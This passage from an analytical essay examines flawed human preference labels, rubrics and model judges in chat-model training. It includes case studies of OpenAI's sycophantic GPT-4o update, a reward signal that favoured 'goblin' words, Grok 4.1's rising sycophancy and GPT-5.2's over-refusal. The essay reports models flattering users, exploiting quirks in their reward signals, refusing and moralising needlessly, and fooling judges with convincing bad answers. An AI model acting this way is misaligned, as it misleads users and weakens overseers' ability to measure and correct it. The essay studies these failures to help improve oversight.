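The larger group, in which one to three models agreed with the annotator, contains fewer obvious mistakes. In many of the harmlessness pairs, both answers were bad (both might explain how to cheat in an exam, for example), but the annotator and the reward models still had to pick one. A "both are bad" option would fix this. In some helpfulness pairs, one answer addressed the question directly and the other asked for more information. People differed over which approach they liked, and relabelling would not settle that disagreement.

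The committee is also not fully independent. Five of its eight models were trained partly on HH-RLHF itself, so they may have learned some of the errors the committee is meant to detect. Six were trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. When all eight reject a label, some of those votes may repeat GPT-4's judgment. The committee will also miss any bias that its models share with the annotators.

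Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data by reversing the labels that no model supported and removing the harmlessness pairs whose labels one to three models supported. In 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a chat model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 against one trained on the original data.

A separate reward model scored the answers of the model trained on the original data at 5.30 on average, and those of the model trained on the cleaned data at 7.32. But a cruder method, which reversed every label that most of the committee disagreed with, including those where people had merely differed in taste, scored 7.40. The cruder method might produce better answers, or the scoring model might favor the same kinds of answers as the committee. Only human evaluators could determine which explanation is right, and both evaluations used models.

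The committee is still a good way to choose which labels to recheck. A model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF labels correctly predicted 72% of held-out labels, compared with the 89.6% that Xu and colleagues report for the same dataset in their routing experiment. The human labels in the routing experiment were probably cleaner or more predictable than the published ones, so a company shouldn't expect the same accuracy from ordinary data.

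### Replacing preferences with requirements

For some tasks, a company can have a program check whether an answer is right instead of asking annotators which answer is better. The program can test whether code runs, whether a calculation is correct, or whether a reply is in Hindi. Neither an annotator's fatigue nor an answer's confident tone then affects the score. The tests can be faulty, as the coding benchmarks show, but an engineer only has to repair a test once for all future answers.

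Most legal or medical questions have no such test. For these, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a model can check answers against each criterion. A rubric for a question about eviction might require the right notice period and a warning about local exceptions. If the rubric takes 3.5 hours to write at $100 an hour, it costs $350, as much as seven expert comparisons in the earlier budget, but the model can use it to grade any number of answers, including those from next year's model.

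A good rubric makes the choice of model judge much less important. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small, cheap models grading exam answers gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. *RAVEL* (2026) likewise found that a high-quality reference answer did the most to make a judge agree with people's preferences about writing, followed by the rubric.

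This makes rubrics most reliable where someone has already worked out the answer, and less reliable where the judge has to interpret a criterion. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a model graded the same answers to open-ended legal tasks. The model matched an expert on 79.4% of rubric items on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Some mismatches may reflect disagreement among the experts, so the model's error rate could be below 20%.

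Han and Kim tested a panel of five models on medical conversations in which physicians had judged whether each answer met a criterion. They measured agreement with the physicians' majority using macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for a perfect match. The panel scored between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on the rubric's wording. They set most of the models to reason as little as possible, so the panel might do better with more reasoning.

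They also tested whether models could improve a rubric without human labels. The method finds the criteria on which the model judges disagree most and has another model rewrite them more clearly. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for any number of judges, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Training sessions can have the same effect on human annotators. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

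### Mistakes in the rubric

People still write most of the rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in fields without objective tests, such as financial analysis and advertising. Some workers write rubrics, others grade those rubrics, and others use them to grade a model's answers.

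Nearly all the interviewed workers who had worked for the vendor Mercor described projects in which requirements grew while pay and time limits shrank. One woman wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics. On a later project she had to do the same work and also make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 less an hour.

A retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot make the text sound more human. Mercor and its competitors forbid using chatbots this way because they sell verified human expertise.

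She used the chatbots only for a question, but someone who has to write both a question and a rubric before the deadline could easily use them for the rubric too. The rubric would then reward answers that meet the chatbot's criteria, and the company would believe a specialist had chosen those criteria.

A mistake in a rubric also does more damage than a mistake in a preference label, which affects only one comparison. If a rubric awards a point for citing a law that no longer applies, and the company uses it to score 1,000 answers during training, the model has 1,000 chances to learn the mistake. But a reviewer can spot a wrong criterion by reading it, while a bias spread across thousands of annotators' choices is much harder to see. A company that pays for careful review of its rubrics can therefore correct many scores at once.

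### Checking the judge

A company can't tell how good a model judge is without labels it trusts more than the judge's, but those labels can easily come from a model too. The evaluation in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) covers 54 examples of code quality. People scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its figures therefore mostly measure a judge's agreement with another model. An agreement rate of 80% measured on only the 15 human-scored examples would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

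About 700 expert labels would reduce that uncertainty to 3 points. At $50 each, they would cost $35,000, and separate checks in 20 subjects would cost $700,000 in total. Any large AI company can afford this, and the checks would take far fewer expert hours than labelling the training data.

The harder problem is that the check expires. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it approves good answers at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate *f*, the company can correct for its errors:

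$$\text{share of good answers} = \frac{\text{share approved} - f}{t - f}$$

If the judge approves 72% of a model's answers, the formula gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.70, so 70% are good. Suppose further training makes the model's bad answers more convincing without making more of its answers good, and the judge starts to approve 60% of the bad ones. It then approves 81% of all answers. With the old error rates, the formula puts the share of good answers at 85%, although it is still 70%.

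*Robust LLM Evaluation* builds both error rates into its estimates and lets them differ between kinds of answer. It notes that most existing systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. The company needs new expert labels on the new model's answers to notice a change like the one in the example. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on executives' decisions, found this hard to sustain. Over time, an organisation loses access to the experts who took part, and it can't add newer models without repeating the whole study. A company that relies on a model judge needs far fewer experts than one that labels everything by hand, but it has to keep them available for as long as it keeps training.

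## Why a company may leave a known defect in place

A company can know about a defect for years without removing it. To remove it, the company has to find the affected labels, work out how to correct them without causing other damage, and have a reason to put this ahead of other work. Money speeds up the search and pays for the correction, but managers decide whether the correction takes priority.

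### Where companies get stuck

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received a run of worrying emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the company couldn't see how widespread disturbing conversations were. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

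Finding a defect's cause can take longer than noticing the defect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with them, staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. They didn't find the cause until the following spring. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. A reward signal designed to encourage that personality had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

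OpenAI doesn't say whether human labels shaped that signal. Undeserved praise would have been harder to trace than mentions of goblins, which a computer can count, because software can't easily tell whether a compliment is deserved.

Even when a company has found the source of a defect, it may be unable to fix it without losing other improvements. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version it restored was also sycophantic, as Altman had publicly acknowledged. But that version had improved at maths, science and coding. OpenAI had no version with those gains that didn't also flatter users, and it didn't want to lose them by going back further.

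A company can also measure a defect, have a way to reduce it, and release the model anyway. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results on a sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 7%. Grok 4.1's rate was 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. xAI had trained the new model to be less sycophantic and found that the training helped, so other changes presumably increased sycophancy by more than the training reduced it. xAI published these figures on the day it announced the model, without explaining why it accepted the increase.

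### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, four days after the release, OpenAI blamed the withdrawn update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

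A modest change in the weights can be enough to make a model favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering one 2 points ahead. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. In the idealised version of training used earlier, with the same settings, the trained model gives the frank answer 98% of the time with the lower weight and 12% with the higher one. The posts don't give the real weights.

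Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which the company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The users who got the update seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return each day.

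None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the release.

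OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Complaints began immediately. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

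The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. It also committed to offering users an optional early test phase and to blocking a release over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

The new reward signal came from users' clicks, not from paid annotators, so better annotators or more review of their labels would not have removed the defect. But a company with biased annotator labels can face the same decision. OpenAI had a standard in the Model Spec and knew that sycophancy was a risk, but it had only a feeling, and no measurement, to weigh against A/B results that favored release.

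More A/B testing of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to show whether a new version made those signs worse.

### Defects that raise a number

Companies have a reason to tolerate a defect that makes their product more popular. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces much of GPT-4o's success to training on users' choices between responses shown side by side, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day.

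Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on them. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models' answers. One person described the effect on ChatGPT's daily users as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using these signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

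xAI's model also became more popular as its sycophancy rate rose. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred it to the previous version 64.78% of the time, a lead of about 0.6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. On LM Arena, Grok 4 had ranked 33rd, while Grok 4.1 took first place. The sycophancy may not have caused any of this, since xAI had also worked on the model's style and helpfulness. Nor is it clear that human feedback caused the sycophancy, because xAI used other AI models to score qualities such as personality.

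For a large company, new labels may cost less than the revenue lost by switching to the corrected model. By the earlier estimate, three expert opinions on each of a million pairs would cost $150 million in wages. If the corrected model were slightly less appealing and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue lost 1% of it, that would be $200 million a year.

A company can also lose users and money because of a defect. Some people liked OpenAI's April update in small tests, but their reaction was a poor guide to everyone else's, and the company's most vocal users hated it. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause mental illness, but the suits gave the company a strong reason to act.

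But competition then pushed OpenAI to attract more users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low reposted. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without agreeing too much.

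### Repairs that cause other faults

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was also better at recognising mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

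Some of them never accepted the replacement. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a small group was begging Altman not to shut GPT-4o down. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". OpenAI said it had considered such users' wish for warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded preachy. The new version was supposed to refuse and moralise less.

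Caution can irritate so many people because the users it is meant to protect are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 0.07% of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among a million users, it correctly flags about 630 and wrongly flags nearly 20,000, so about 97% of the cautious replies go to users who don't need them. The company can make the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the people it was meant to protect.

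These episodes don't prove that sycophancy and coldness are two ends of one scale. A friend can be warm and still say that a business plan is bad. OpenAI now lets users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the model's warmth, so it treats tone as separable from the content of an answer. Finding out whether training can change warmth and sycophancy independently would require comparing several versions of a model on both qualities, with evaluators who judge warmth separately from agreement.

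### Patches and deadlines

Relabelling a million pairs with general annotators would cost $1.7 million in wages by the earlier estimate, and the company would then have to retrain the model. Adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions instead would cost almost nothing.

OpenAI used both kinds of repair on the goblins. It removed the reward signal that favoured them and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to discourage this.

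That was a sensible response to a harmless quirk, but an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction. The habit can spread while the instruction hides it, because companies train new models partly on older models' answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. Postponing the full repair could be a bigger problem for sycophancy, because a simple word filter wouldn't remove the flattering examples later.

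Release schedules make patches more attractive. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. If fresh labels take six weeks to arrive, as in Lambert's example of a small contract, only four weeks remain for training and testing. GPT-5.2 came out about a month after GPT-5.1, which left too little time even for the labels to arrive. According to Low, some employees asked to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it, but executives overruled them.

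A deadline can explain why one release contains a known defect. It is a weaker explanation if the defect remains in several releases, because the company can order labels for the next model while it finishes the current one. Managers also set the deadlines, so "no time" often means they considered the release more important than the repair.

### Neglect as a rival explanation

These explanations apply only if someone weighed the options. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps the company skipped a check to save money. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, but in April 2025 OpenAI still didn't require one before a release. OpenAI's staff were working on such tests, so the company hadn't ignored the problem, but it had delayed a relatively cheap precaution. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was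 not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

xAI's model card contains a smaller but clearer oversight. The company had meant to test whether its models refused harmful requests in six languages, but a mistake in the settings meant that earlier published results covered only English. No user preferred the mistake, and xAI could correct it without buying any labels.

Companies can also overlook a defect when they write the annotation guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that companies often don't think to give annotators criteria that cover biases such as sycophancy. A company can make this omission whether it spends $500,000 or $1 billion on labels.

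Cost-cutting is harder to establish as a reason. A large total budget doesn't rule it out, because a company can spend heavily on new labels and still refuse to pay for audits of the old ones. Internal records could distinguish cost-cutting from other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The defect raises a metric | Managers saw that the corrected version scored lower and chose the other one | The corrected version scored just as well |
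| The repair causes another fault | Staff tried several repairs and measured the side effects | A similar repair worked elsewhere without them |
| A patch is cheaper | Staff compared the costs and planned when to make the full repair | Staff kept adding patches without such a plan |
| The schedule leaves no time | The defect disappears from the first model trained after the diagnosis | It persists in models trained long afterwards |
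| Neglect | Nobody was responsible for the defect, and nobody ran an inexpensive test for it | Managers examined the evidence and recorded why they waited |
| Cost-cutting | Managers cancelled or refused a check because of its price | The check had funding, but staff or specialists were unavailable |

For the GPT-4o update, the public evidence supports two of these explanations. OpenAI says it released the update because of favourable user data, and without a sycophancy test, it had no measurement that contradicted those data. The goblins fit the schedule explanation better. If that explanation is right, models that began training after OpenAI removed the faulty signal should produce far fewer goblins.

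### What outsiders can infer

The defects that outsiders see are unrepresentative, because companies repair many others before release. Suppose a company finds 80 defects that are easy to repair and 20 that are hard. It repairs 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 82 of the 100. Users see only the remaining 18, of which 14 are hard. They could easily conclude, wrongly, that the company rarely repairs anything or that most labelling defects are hard to repair.

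Companies seldom publish the information that would correct this impression. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covers data and training in one paragraph. It lists "data from users or contractors" among the sources and mentions human feedback, but not how many labels xAI bought, what it paid or how it checked them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also describes its training data in general terms, as "diverse datasets". OpenAI's statement about balancing user feedback with expert review doesn't reveal how much review there is, or how often a reviewer's objection outweighs a favourable A/B test.

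Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap with public data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no openly available model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The chip company Nvidia released the largest recent public datasets of human preferences for models.

Outsiders can compare a released model with earlier versions and show that it has become more sycophantic, but they can't tell whether the change came from annotators, users' clicks, AI feedback or the weights that engineers gave to each. Much of what the public knows about GPT-4o came out because the failure was embarrassing enough that OpenAI explained it and journalists interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The public would probably not have learned about a defect that the company caught a week before release.

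Companies could disclose much more without releasing the labels themselves. They could publish the share of labels that a second person checked, annotators' results on questions with known answers, and a list of the defects they found and repaired. The list would be especially useful if it also included the defects they decided to leave in place and why.
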